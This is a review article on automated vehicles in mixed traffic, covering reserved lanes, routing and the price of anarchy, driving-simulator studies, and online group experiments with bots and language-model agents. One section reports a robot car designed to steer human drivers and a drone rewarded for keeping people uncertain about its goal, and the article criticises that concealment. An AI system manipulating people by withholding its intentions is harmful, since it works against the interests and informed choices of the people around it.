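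The researchers in effect assumed this result, because their automated cars keep the short headway behind any vehicle, so grouping them cannot raise capacity. For a single two-lane road, they show algebraically that the two designs give equal travel times once the reserved lane is full, and that mixing is better before then. The simulation also leaves out delays from lane changes, which they expect would make the reserved lane perform even worse.

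The effects on the wider network depend less on that assumption. With half the cars automated, traffic on the expressways increased under both designs, and the increase was almost three times as large with the reserved lane. But the automated cars had to reach the expressways on roads that were already congested, which delayed human drivers on those roads. The extra traffic would have looked like a success if only the expressways had been studied.

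### Why the thresholds disagree

On roads with traffic lights, congestion alone can change whether a reserved lane helps. *Impact and Implementation of Reserved Lanes for Automated Driving* (Gutesa, 2020) simulated two stretches of US Route 1 in New Jersey, with automated cars making up from 0 to 100 per cent of traffic. A computer sent these cars recommended speeds for getting through the signals efficiently, which were easier to follow in an empty lane.

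For moderate traffic, Gutesa concludes by recommending one reserved lane when automated vehicles make up 30 per cent of traffic and a second at 50 per cent, although an earlier passage gives 10 per cent for the first lane. At 30 per cent, travel time fell by about 2 per cent without a reserved lane and by 3.5 to 5 per cent with one. For heavy traffic, Gutesa recommends no reserved lane below 60 per cent, because the remaining lanes would be overloaded. Even above 60 per cent, the benefit was hard to detect. At the first site, travel time fell by 5.9 to 7.4 per cent with reserved lanes and by 5.7 to 7.8 per cent without them.

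| Analysis | Road | Share at which a reserved lane helps | Measure and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane formula, strict segregation | Motorway | 59 to 73% | Throughput, compared with mixing |
| Talebpour and colleagues | Two lanes | Above 50% | Throughput |
| Talebpour and colleagues | Four lanes | Above 30% | Throughput |
| *A Queueing Model and Analysis* | Heavily congested highway | Automated majority | Travel time and throughput, compared with no automated cars |
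| Ivanchev and colleagues | All of Singapore | Never | Average travel time, compared with mixing |
| Gutesa | Signals, moderate traffic | 10 or 30% | Travel time, compared with mixing |
| Gutesa | Signals, heavy traffic | Above 60%, marginally | Travel time, compared with mixing |

The number of lanes explains part of the disagreement. In Ivanchev and colleagues' formula, one reserved lane fills up when autonomous vehicles make up 64 per cent of traffic on a two-lane road, 47 per cent with three lanes, 31 per cent with five and 26.5 per cent with six.

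Whether a reserved lane appears to help also depends on what the researchers compare. A reserved lane can be better than a road with no automated cars but worse than letting those cars mix with other traffic. It can also help the automated cars while lengthening the average journey, as in Singapore.

Congestion can raise or lower the threshold, because as traffic increases, extra capacity becomes more valuable but taking a lane from human drivers also delays them more. Gutesa's automated cars benefit in moderate traffic because a clear lane helps them catch green lights, an effect that the queueing model for highways does not include.

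Where a road already has a carpool or toll lane, an authority could reserve that lane for automated vehicles instead of taking one from ordinary traffic. In simulations of such conversions, the general lanes are still more congested when automated vehicles make up as much as about 30 per cent of traffic, and much less congested at 40 to 50 per cent.

A reserved lane can also have too many users. *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow* (2025) simulated a restricted lane and varied the share of vehicles allowed to use it. Delays were lowest when about 20 per cent had access. At 40 per cent or more, merging became inefficient and speeds fell along the whole road. These results are consistent with the higher thresholds above, because the study varied access to the lane, not the share of automated cars. If half the cars on such a road were automated, the authority could admit only some of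 them, such as those with several passengers.

An authority therefore cannot apply a threshold from a published study directly to its own road. It would need to know how closely the automated cars on sale follow human drivers, how many lanes the road has and how full it is at rush hour. A software update can change the following distance.

### The safety argument for separation

A reserved lane could also make roads safer, because automated cars and human drivers who are never in the same lane cannot misjudge each other's braking or compete for the same gap. Drivers in the cut-in model accepted gaps about half as long in front of automated cars as in front of human-driven ones. At 80 kilometres an hour, a car covers 12 metres in about half a second, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

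However, automated cars still have to cross the ordinary lanes to reach their own and to exit. Reserving the lane furthest from the ramps requires the least rebuilding, according to *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), but on a four-lane motorway cars need three lane changes to reach it and three more to exit. When few cars are automated, the reserved lane would also be much faster than the lane beside it, so cars would have to merge despite a large difference in speed. Separation would reduce encounters between automated and human-driven cars along most of the road but concentrate them near the ramps.

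Simulations provide little evidence that reserved lanes improve safety. Simulated cars usually follow rules that prevent collisions, so researchers often count conflicts instead, moments when two vehicles would collide if neither changed course. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies* cites findings that automated cars reduce conflicts, but these findings concern automation in general, not separate lanes. The study of automated trucks cites 2022 work by He and colleagues, who found only a limited safety improvement at merges when few vehicles were automated.

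That study also points out that all the research it reviews on reserved lanes uses models in which human drivers behave the same way regardless of the road layout or the vehicles around them. Such models would miss any added risk from people who follow the car ahead more closely when driving beside a platoon.

### When drivers choose their own routes

A faster road attracts more traffic, so its benefits can disappear or move elsewhere. Researchers usually study this by assuming selfish routing, in which each driver takes the quickest route given what everyone else does. Traffic then settles into a Wardrop equilibrium, where nobody can save time by switching routes. Total travel time may still be higher than necessary, because drivers ignore the delay they cause to others.

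The price of anarchy measures this waste as the total travel time under the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total a planner could achieve by assigning routes. If all vehicles are alike and travel time rises linearly with traffic, the ratio is at most 4/3.

*The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2017) proved with an extreme example that, with two types of vehicle, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. This is the ratio of total travel time when travelers choose their own routes to the lowest possible total. In a version with round numbers, 100 human drivers and 900 automated cars travel between the same two places. The first road always takes an hour. On the second, automated cars cause no delay, and travel time rises from zero with no human drivers to 30 minutes with all 100. If travelers choose for themselves, everyone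 takes the second road, for a total of 500 hours. A planner would send the human drivers down the first road and the automated cars down the second, for a total of 100 hours.

The planner's solution segregates the traffic, giving automated and human-driven cars a whole road each. This saves 400 hours in total but doubles each human driver's journey time. Only people in automated cars gain, so human drivers would have good reason to object unless they received something in return.

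Real automated cars do take up space, which limits the waste. If a human driver adds at most k times as much delay as an automated car, and k is less than 4, the price of anarchy cannot exceed 4 ÷ (4 − k). With headways of 1.8 seconds for human drivers and 0.9 seconds for automated cars, k is 2 and the limit is also 2. Lazar and colleagues cite research in which cars outside a platoon needed about 2.5 times as much headway as cars inside one, which gives a limit of about 2.7. These limits are worst cases, and an actual road network may come much closer to the planner's total.

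Separating traffic by road can help even if mixing does not reduce capacity, because automation may raise capacity more on one road than on another. In their paper on capacity, Lazar and colleagues modelled two parallel roads on which automated cars could follow any vehicle closely. They proved that a planner who controls every car can always minimize total delay by putting all the cars of at least one type on a single road. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) gives an example in which the optimal plan sends only automated cars onto the road where platooning works best.

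### How more automated cars can increase total delay

Replacing ordinary cars with automated ones can increase total travel time, even though the automated cars take up less room. *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (Mehr and Horowitz, 2019) proved that this cannot happen if all traffic has the same origin and destination and automation multiplies the capacity of every road by the same factor, but it can happen if either condition fails.

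One example has three towns, A, B and C. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take one minute per unit of traffic. A direct road from A to C takes 90 minutes plus one minute per unit. Drivers going from A to C can take the direct road or go through B. On the road from A to B, an automated car causes a quarter as much delay as an ordinary one. The table shows what happens when all the cars travelling only from A to B become automated.

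| Trip | Units of traffic | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |
| Total travel time | | 10,676 | 10,829 |

At first, only one unit of the traffic from A to C goes through B. Automation makes the road from A to B faster, so 5.25 units now go through B. They join the much busier road from B to C and delay everyone on it. The drivers going from A to C save time and those going from A to B save even more, but the 90 units going from B to C lose more in total than the others gain.

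The increase is only 1.4 per cent, and the example is artificial. But Mehr and Horowitz point out that early buyers of automated cars may live in wealthier districts, so automation could well arrive on some routes long before others. If automation raises capacity by the same factor on every road, the worst outcome is limited. If travel times also rise linearly with traffic, total travel time can never exceed 4/3 of its level without automated cars.

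That limit does not apply to networks where automation increases capacity more on some roads than on others. In another of Mehr and Horowitz's examples, total travel time was higher with every car automated than with none, although every road had gained capacity. This is a form of Braess's paradox, in which adding or widening a road increases total travel time. Reserving lanes on only some motorways would add to such differences between roads, although Mehr and Horowitz did not model reserved lanes.

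An authority might reduce the waste by influencing only the automated cars. Lazar and colleagues also studied a planner who assigns routes to these cars while human drivers choose their own. In some equilibria, all the human drivers use one road, and the automated cars on the other road take longer. Passengers in those cars would have to accept slower journeys for the benefit of others, or the authority would have to compensate them. These models assume that human drivers know every travel time and always choose the quickest route. Group experiments with a choice of two roads can test these assumptions.

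## Simulator studies of how people drive around automated cars

Calculations of lane capacity usually assume that people drive the same way however many automated cars are nearby. Researchers can test this in a driving simulator, where the same person can drive the same road with and without automated cars. These studies have found that people change how closely they follow and how readily they give way.

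### Influence across a lane boundary

Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014), in *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, asked 30 people to follow a vehicle along a simulated motorway. Vehicles in nearby platoons kept a time headway of 0.3 seconds in one condition and 1.4 seconds in another, and a third condition had no platoons. Drivers' average and minimum headways were significantly shorter beside the closely spaced platoons than beside the widely spaced ones. Drivers also spent more time at headways below 1 second, which the researchers treated as a safety threshold.

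*Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle* (Gouy, Diels and colleagues, 2013) reports a weaker influence in an earlier experiment with 42 drivers. Beside platoons with 0.3-second headways, those drivers came very close to the shortest headway they felt safe with, but did not go below it. The later experiment used platoons of trucks, which are easier to notice, and drivers spent longer beside them.

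Copying a platoon's short gaps is dangerous because a human driver does not receive the platoon's braking signals and has to see the car ahead slow down. If both cars brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a time gap at least as long as their reaction time. With the 0.8-second delay that Molnár and colleagues gave their simulated drivers, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 22 metres before it starts to brake.

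*The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues, 2021), a study from Delft University of Technology, compared this influence in a reserved lane and in mixed traffic. In the study, 51 people drove an ordinary car on a three-lane motorway, once with no automated cars, once with small platoons of them in every lane, and once with platoons only in a reserved lane behind a painted buffer. The automated share was 43 per cent in both drives with platoons, and the platoons kept headways of 0.3 seconds.

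Beside a lane reserved for automated cars, people followed the car ahead 0.128 seconds more closely than they did with no automated cars on the road, a difference of about 3.6 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. Headways of 1.5 seconds or less made up 43 per cent of the car-following records, compared with 36 per cent without automated cars. Drivers also accepted gaps up to 12.7 per cent smaller when merging from a slip road. In mixed traffic, neither their headways nor the gaps they accepted at slip roads changed significantly. The reserved lane separated the automated cars from human drivers but increased their influence on how people drove, probably because people saw one platoon after another.

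Knowing which cars were automated may have affected participants as much as the concentration of platoons did. Razmi Rad and colleagues told them that every car in the reserved lane was automated, but in mixed traffic participants could not tell which cars were. The result for mixed traffic is also unsettled. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, a simulator study with 18 participants, people did change their speed and following gaps when they shared lanes with automated cars.

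A barrier that hides the platoons may reduce their influence on human drivers. In a simulator study summarised by the Delft researchers, Schoenmakers and colleagues (2021) found that people followed more closely beside a reserved lane with open access or a painted buffer. When a barrier partly blocked the view, their headways were only marginally different from those with no automated cars.

In the two-lane example used earlier, cutting human drivers' headway from 1.8 seconds to 1.67 would raise their lane's capacity from 2,000 cars an hour to about 2,150. But stop-and-go waves would also grow more easily, and the lane would have no automated cars to damp them.

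### Driving in the reserved lane

The same group then studied people inside the lane. In *The impact of the presence and utilization policy of a dedicated lane* (Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues, 2024), 48 people drove a simulated car with a self-driving mode. They could switch the mode on or off, adjust its speed and choose a headway of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. Automated cars made up 40 per cent of traffic.

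At the same speed, headways were 0.159 seconds shorter in the reserved lane than in ordinary lanes. When moving into the reserved lane to overtake, drivers accepted gaps 0.444 seconds (about 13 per cent) smaller. Where the limit was 120 kilometres an hour, speeds averaged 109 in the reserved lane, compared with 99 for cars driving themselves in ordinary lanes and 98 for those under manual control.

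Much of the added risk comes from the higher speed. People lengthened their headway by about 0.05 seconds for each extra metre per second, so on the 120-kilometre-an-hour stretches the higher speed would offset most of the reduction in headway. However, braking distance is about 21 per cent longer from 109 kilometres an hour than from 99. A car entering the lane also has to fit into a smaller gap between faster vehicles, which leaves less room for a mistake. Razmi Rad and colleagues therefore recommend automating every lane change into and out of the reserved lane.

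In the experiment, when people could use automation in any lane, having a reserved lane did not make them use it more. This is some evidence against the argument that reserved lanes would encourage automation, though the experiment did not test whether they affect what cars people buy.

People may keep short headways after they leave the lane. In *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (2021), drivers followed more closely after taking back control from an automated system, especially if the system had kept a short headway. They did not seem to notice the change. By contrast, Gouy and colleagues found no carry-over from one platoon condition to the next. Riding in a car that follows closely may have a longer-lasting effect than seeing other cars do it.

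### Taking turns to give way

Drivers who meet repeatedly at a narrow place can share the delay by taking turns to give way. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested whether people still do this when their cars help them avoid collisions. They paired 300 people online, and each person remotely drove a small robot car using the view from its camera. The two cars in each pair approached each other on a single-lane road. A car that left the road to let the other pass lost 75 per cent of its speed.

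Each pair played ten rounds. A driver could earn up to $1.50 a round. The pay fell as the trip took longer, and a driver earned nothing if the trip took more than 30 seconds or ended in a crash. This is a version of the game of chicken. Suppose a clear run is worth $1.00 and swerving costs 40 cents. If both drivers go straight, they crash and get nothing. If one swerves, that driver gets 60 cents and the other gets a dollar. Drivers who take turns swerving therefore average 80 cents each per round, while drivers who both always swerve get 60 cents each.

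The researchers varied the cars' assistance and let half of the pairs send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds that were part of a turn-taking sequence, with 15 pairs in each cell:

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

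Automatic steering swerved both cars off the road at the last moment if neither driver had done so. This removed the risk of a head-on crash, which was the reason to give way. If the automatic swerve costs 30 cents, a driver who goes straight gets a dollar if the other gives way and 70 cents if not, while a driver who gives way gets 60 cents in either case. Going straight is always better for the individual, but two drivers who both do it get 70 cents each instead of the 80 they could average by taking turns. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

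When drivers could not send messages, one driver gave way in 34.6 per cent of rounds with no assistance but in only 4.7 per cent with automatic steering. With automatic steering, drivers also approached each other faster, so even when one swerved early, the other had little time to take advantage of it. Allowing messages did not help, because people sent them only 42.3 per cent of the time without assistance and 15.3 per cent with automatic steering, often too late for the other driver to receive them.

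Automatic braking did not cause this harm. It stopped the cars once, at a fixed distance, and left the drivers to decide who would go around. In rounds without messages, one driver gave way 48.6 per cent of the time, significantly more than with no assistance, but the increase in turn-taking was not significant. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the important difference is whether a system supports or replaces people's decisions.

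The loss of turn-taking did not cost the drivers money. Among pairs who could send messages, drivers with automatic steering earned 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for those without assistance. They even earned more than the drivers who took turns. The automatic swerve was evidently cheaper than in the example above, so giving up turn-taking may have been sensible. With both systems on, however, the cars stopped and then moved slowly around each other, which cost more than swerving by choice. Payoffs do not explain why people rarely took turns in this condition, since doing so would have paid best. The researchers suggest that these drivers no longer saw avoiding a crash as a problem they shared.

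In a supplementary experiment, automatic steering switched on or off after five rounds. Drivers adjusted quickly when it came on, but did not give way significantly more often after it went off. With only 15 pairs and five remaining rounds, this is weak evidence of a lasting change in habits. Both drivers in a pair always had the same assistance, so the experiment does not show what happens when a person in an ordinary car meets someone whose car swerves automatically, which would be common in mixed traffic.

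Assistance that leaves the driver in charge can also damp stop-and-go waves. *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov, 2022) describes an accelerator pedal that used the FollowerStopper rule from the Arizona ring to stiffen when the driver should ease off. In tests with 24 people on a simulated ring road, driving with the pedal cleared jams better than manual driving but less well than full automation. When the simulated sensors failed without warning, the pedal led to fewer unsafe situations than full automation, probably because drivers were already using the pedals.

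### Influence that wears off

Engineers can also program a car to change how other people drive. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated car whose goal was to slow another driver without a collision. Its program predicted the driver's best response to each possible move and chose its own move accordingly. For example, it might pull in front of the driver because it predicted the driver would brake.

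People met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. In an online version, 45 participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. Another 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, after practising until they reached expert-level scores. This made it less likely that later improvement came simply from learning the controls.

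The car slowed people at first, but they learned to anticipate it. By the last encounter, online participants tried to pass significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had seldom yielded even at first. The in-person drivers travelled significantly further in the last encounter than in the first, by about 1.1 standard deviations. The program failed because it was designed on the assumption that people would always respond to the same move in the same way.

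Sagheb and colleagues propose a program that also models how people learn. It estimates a driver's current strategy, such as yielding or accelerating, and how the car's actions will change that strategy. Since it cannot observe either directly, it assigns probabilities to a range of possibilities and updates them as the driver acts. It then chooses the car's actions based on their expected effect on both the current encounter and later ones.

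Twenty people drove against this new program, the original, and a version of the original with random noise added to its actions, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The new program held drivers back more than either alternative. At the intersection, it could still get across first at the end, and it caused fewer collisions. Participants found it harder to predict, but unpredictability alone was not enough to keep holding drivers back, since people learned to get past the noisy version.

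A simpler version of the method, which the researchers tested on a drone, deliberately made its behaviour hard to read. To the drone's ordinary score for completing its task, they added a bonus for keeping people uncertain about its goal:

score = task reward + λ × the person's uncertainty about the drone's goal

The number λ sets the weight given to the uncertainty. In practice, the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 crossings with each of 11 people, it spent significantly less time backing away from them than a drone with the original program did.

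### Whether cars should steer other drivers

A driver who slows down for such a car has not agreed to be influenced this way and may not know that the car is designed to make them slow down. Slowing down was also against the driver's interests in these experiments, since participants earned points for making progress. A manufacturer could use the same method to get its customers through junctions sooner by delaying other drivers.

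One reply is that all driving influences other people. Human drivers edge forward at junctions to make others wait, and the wave-damping cars on Interstate 24 slowed the commuters behind them without their consent. Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's influence on people "inevitable" and point out that drivers can learn to drive aggressively even around a car that always yields. If influence is inevitable, engineers need to predict its effects to limit the harmful ones.

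That is a good reason to study influence, but it does not justify concealment. A turn signal changes what other drivers do by giving them accurate information, whereas the drone gained an advantage by withholding it. A wave-damping car could carry a sign explaining its purpose and still smooth the traffic behind it, but the drone's method would be much less effective if people knew what it was trying to do.

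Unpredictability may also make encounters worse for everyone involved. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters in which 96 people controlled pedestrians and vehicles at a simulated crossing. It became clear early who would go first in the encounters with the highest combined scores, but only late in those that ended in a collision. When the researchers built predictability and two other principles of human coordination into an AI model, its total score with people was 43 per cent higher than that of human pairs.

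The two studies are compatible because they had different goals. Yang and colleagues measured how well both sides did, while the Virginia Tech car was designed only to slow the other driver. A regulator could reasonably allow cars to influence people in order to avoid a collision or smooth traffic, and still forbid designs that depend on hiding what the car will do.

### What simulators cannot show

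People may be bolder in a simulator than on a road because nobody gets hurt. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) compared the robot-car game with a virtual copy, using 120 pairs. Without automatic steering or messages, pairs crashed in 18.7 per cent of rounds in the virtual version and 11.3 per cent with robot cars. When people could send messages, the rates were 22.7 and 10.7 per cent.

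The effect on turn-taking was less consistent. With messages, pairs took turns more often with the robot cars (24.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 17.3 in the virtual version), but without messages they did so less often (4.7 compared with 15.3). Researchers therefore cannot correct a simulator result by a fixed amount. With automatic steering, no pair took turns in either version. Even the robot cars posed no danger to their drivers, who were at home.

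Exposure was also short, as in the track tests, so these experiments cannot show how drivers adapt over the long term. Drivers might get used to platoons and stop copying them, or close following might become normal. Each Delft experiment tested only one share of automated cars, so neither can show at what share the influence begins.

Finally, participants know that someone is recording them. This may make them more careful, while the absence of danger makes them less so. Comparing the same person's drives removes such a bias only if it is the same in every drive. Before the 2021 Delft experiment, for example, participants read a leaflet explaining reserved lanes, and some may have guessed that the researchers wanted to see how they drove beside one.

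## Group experiments with people and software agents

Most simulator studies place one person among programmed vehicles, so they cannot show how a group changes when agents join it. Researchers have studied this with online games in which many people and software agents act at the same time and affect one another's results. The games are much simpler than traffic, but researchers can set the number of agents, their behavior and what people know about them.

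### A few noisy bots in a human network

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes 230 sessions of a colouring game with 4,000 human players. Each session had a network of 20 positions, and every player could choose green, orange or purple at any time. The group succeeded when no two linked players had the same colour. Players could see only the colours of those they were linked to. They had five minutes, and everyone's bonus of up to $3 shrank as time passed. In 180 sessions, bots (simple software agents) replaced three of the people without the others knowing.

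Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 networks, in a median time of 232.4 seconds. They often got stuck even though nobody was playing badly, because getting unstuck required someone to make a move that looked like a mistake. Suppose Ann and Bob are linked and both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Each will clash with someone whichever colour they pick, so neither has a reason to change. If Ann turns orange anyway, she clashes with her orange neighbour instead. But that neighbour may now be able to turn green, because Ann no longer is, and that would remove the clash.

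The bots chose a colour every 1.5 seconds, about as fast as a person reacts, and usually picked the one least common among their neighbours. Shirado and Christakis set them to pick at random instead 0, 10 or 30 per cent of the time. They also placed the bots in the best-connected, least-connected or random positions.

Only one of the nine combinations clearly helped. When bots with 10 per cent noise held the best-connected positions, groups solved 17 of 20 networks, and the median time fell by 55.6 per cent to 103.1 seconds. One significant result in nine comparisons (p = 0.015) could be luck, but a joint test of all the conditions also found a difference (p = 0.024). The bots helped most on networks with few possible solutions.

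Other noise levels failed because of their effect on people. Bots that never acted at random reduced the number of clashes, but the people around them also made fewer seemingly wrong moves, so clashes that nobody could resolve lasted longer. Bots with 30 per cent noise made people erratic across the network and increased clashes. With 10 per cent noise, well-connected people experimented more, while people at the edges became steadier. Bots at the edges had too few neighbours to make much difference.

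These bots made up 15 per cent of the players and used only local information, yet they did about as well as fixing three positions in advance to colours from a known solution. They worked about as well in 20 further sessions in which people knew which players were bots. However, the noisier the bots were, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours. People may therefore want to remove an agent next to them even if it helps the group.

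Everyone in the colouring game wanted the same outcome. In a commentary on the experiment, the economist Simon Gächter suggested testing how much noise is needed, and where, in other networks and under other incentives. For *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a game in which cooperating benefits the group but each player is tempted to leave the cooperating to others. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent when bots intervened in who was connected to whom. They found that even a single bot could increase cooperation, including when people knew it was a bot.

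### One warning and many similar agents

Randomness helps a group by making its members act differently. Agents that run on the same language model may do the opposite and all react to the same news in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with a repeated choice between two identical roads. The travel time on each road, in minutes, is

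20 + 80 × (share of players on that road)

If the players split evenly, everyone takes 60 minutes. If 15 of 20 players choose one road, they take 20 + 80 × 0.75 = 80 minutes, while the other five take 20 + 80 × 0.25 = 40. The average for all 20 is then 70 minutes. In general, the average is 60 + 160 × (share on one road − ½)², which reaches 100 minutes when everyone takes the same road.

The researchers began with groups of 50 agents and no people. Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode off. It received its own road and travel time for the past five days and a traffic message that was the same for every agent. The table gives the median result of ten runs with each message:

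| Traffic message | What the agents did | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all switched roads every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | Swung between the roads, less widely over time | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | Split almost evenly | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | About 96% stayed on one road | 95 minutes |

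The warning's prediction proved false because the agents acted on it. They all avoided the emptier road as if others were about to fill it, so it stayed nearly empty. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the journey on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes. Any agent there could have cut its journey to 26.4 minutes if it alone had switched.

The agents kept making the mistake even when the researchers extended all ten runs to 100 rounds. In groups of 20, agents switched roads after a slow day only 3 per cent of the time. The few that had tried the emptier road went back to the crowded one the next day. In one run the researchers examined, agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road in 89 per cent of their stated reasons, although these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

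The same warning barely changed people's travel times. Ezaki and colleagues put 240 people in 12 groups of 20 and paid them more for shorter journeys. Travel times averaged 62.0 minutes in the groups that received yesterday's times and 61.8 in those that received the tip and warning. Twenty players who chose by tossing coins would also average 62 minutes. Agent groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's times and 96 with the tip and warning.

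Differences between people probably helped to keep the roads balanced. Some people nearly always took the emptier road and others nearly always avoided it, so their habits largely cancelled out. The spread of people's habits was three times as wide as chance would produce among identical players, while the spread among the warned agents was no wider than chance.

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers use the same model or algorithm. It is not always harmful, since the same agents split almost evenly when they received only the tip. But one added sentence can sway the whole group at once, leaving too few dissenters to limit the damage.

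A correction sent to everyone can cause a new jam. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times halfway through some runs, at least 96 per cent of agents chose the empty road in the next round. The jam moved to that road, and the average travel time that day was 94 to 100 minutes, though it later settled at 67 to 74.

Sending agents different messages worked better than sending them all the same one. In groups of 20 agents, the average was 65 minutes when five received the warning and the rest received travel times, compared with 71 when all received travel times and 95 when all received the warning. About 70 per cent of agents with travel times chose the emptier road, compared with 4 per cent of those with the warning. At those rates, if 30 per cent of a group receives the warning, the expected share on the emptier road is about 50 per cent (0.7 × 70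 + 0.3 × 4). Using several different models might also help, but the researchers have not tested this.

### People and agents on the same two roads

Ezaki and colleagues then formed 24 mixed groups of 20 players. Eight groups had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. Every player received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many or which ones. The agents' instructions did not mention people.

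The table includes the earlier all-human and all-agent groups for comparison. The last column is calculated from the travel-time formula and shows the average if people and agents each had a road to themselves:

| Agents among 20 players | People choosing the emptier road | Minutes, people | Minutes, agents | Minutes, everyone | Minutes, everyone, with separate roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 61.8 | – | 61.8 | – |
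| 5 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 70 |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 60 |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 70 |
| 20 | – | – | 96 | 96 | – |

("Emptier" here means less crowded the day before.)

People compensated almost completely for the agents' mistake in groups with 5 or 10 agents, but they could not in groups with 15, because the split would be 15 to 5 even if all five people took the other road. The results for the groups with 15 agents, 43.5 minutes for people and 80.2 for agents, are close to the 40 and 80 minutes in the worked example.

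In groups with 15 agents, people learned to choose the emptier road during the game, doing so 62 per cent of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95 per cent in rounds 31 to 40. Across the mixed groups, they switched roads 73 per cent of the time after a slow day and 22 per cent after a fast one, which is enough to find a road that stays empty without understanding the agents. They estimated the share of agents poorly, guessing an average of 63 per cent when the true share was 25 per cent and 69 per cent when it was 75 per cent.

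With 5 agents, separate roads would have been much worse than mixing, because 15 people would have had to share one road. With 10 agents, separation would have saved about two minutes on average and removed the difference between people and agents. With 15, the players had almost separated themselves without any rule, so imposing a division would have changed little. Agents took up as much road as people did, unlike in the calculations of lane capacity, so the best design varied with their share only because of how they and the people behaved.

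The group with 15 agents would have done best if five of the agents had joined the people, with everyone taking 60 minutes. The agents would have saved about 20 minutes on average, but the people would have lost more than 16. People in such a system may therefore have little reason to want someone to correct the agents.

### Who pays for the agents' mistake

If the agents had acted for clients, those clients would have had the slower journeys. In the group of 15 agents and five people, a person who delegated the choice would have travelled for 80 minutes, and one who chose for themselves for about 44. Mixing looks successful by the group average, which fell from 96 minutes with only agents to 71 in this group, but the average does not show this difference.

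The agents benefited from mixing too, since their journeys averaged 96 minutes without people. People gained from the agents' mistake, but each person who took the emptier road also shortened the journeys of everyone on the crowded one.

Ezaki and colleagues present the loss to clients as a hypothesis, because no one in the game lost time or money through an agent. Real clients might overrule an agent that made them late every morning, or switch to another. They would find this harder if the delay were small or if they could not see how others were doing.

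### Other models and the order of recruitment

The agents in the mixed groups all ran on GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off, and other models behaved differently. Ezaki and colleagues called a group frozen if most of its agents stayed on one road and no more than 20 per cent switched on an average day. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash agents never met this definition, and the warning lengthened their journeys by only about 3 and 5 minutes respectively.

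Even so, these models did not do well. They already tended to avoid the emptier road when they received only the tip, and with the warning only 13 per cent of agents chose it. By the formula, that implies an average of at least 82 minutes. Three of the five Claude groups that received the warning switched too often to count as frozen, but by less than one percentage point.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini. With the warning, it averaged 91.5 minutes without reasoning, 70.0 at low reasoning effort and 74.7 at medium. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, froze in all ten runs, including the five without a warning. More reasoning therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem, and similar agents may only reason at greater length before making the same mistake.

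The instructions may explain part of the difference between people and agents. Only the agents were told to consider how other drivers might react to the same information.

The number of agents in a mixed group was also correlated with when its human members arrived. The researchers filled the groups that needed the most people first, so those with 15 agents tended to get the latest arrivals. After a server fault and recruitment problems, they completed six of the 24 groups on later days, when they knew the earlier results.

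In the main test, the roads became less balanced as the number of agents rose (p = 0.004), but this p-value is valid only if the eight sets of groups were independent. If sets recruited at the same time are counted as one, too few remain for any result to be significant. Still, all eight groups with 15 agents were less balanced than every group with fewer agents. Recruitment order is unlikely to explain this, because 15 agents on one road leave the group unbalanced whoever the people are. The order could, however, have affected how quickly people learned to take the other road.

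### Taking advantage of cooperative machines

In the two-road game, people could help themselves without harming the agents. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, studied games in which a person could gain at a machine's expense. They open with the example of a driver deciding whether to let another car merge from a side road, and ask whether the driver would do the same for a self-driving car with no passengers.

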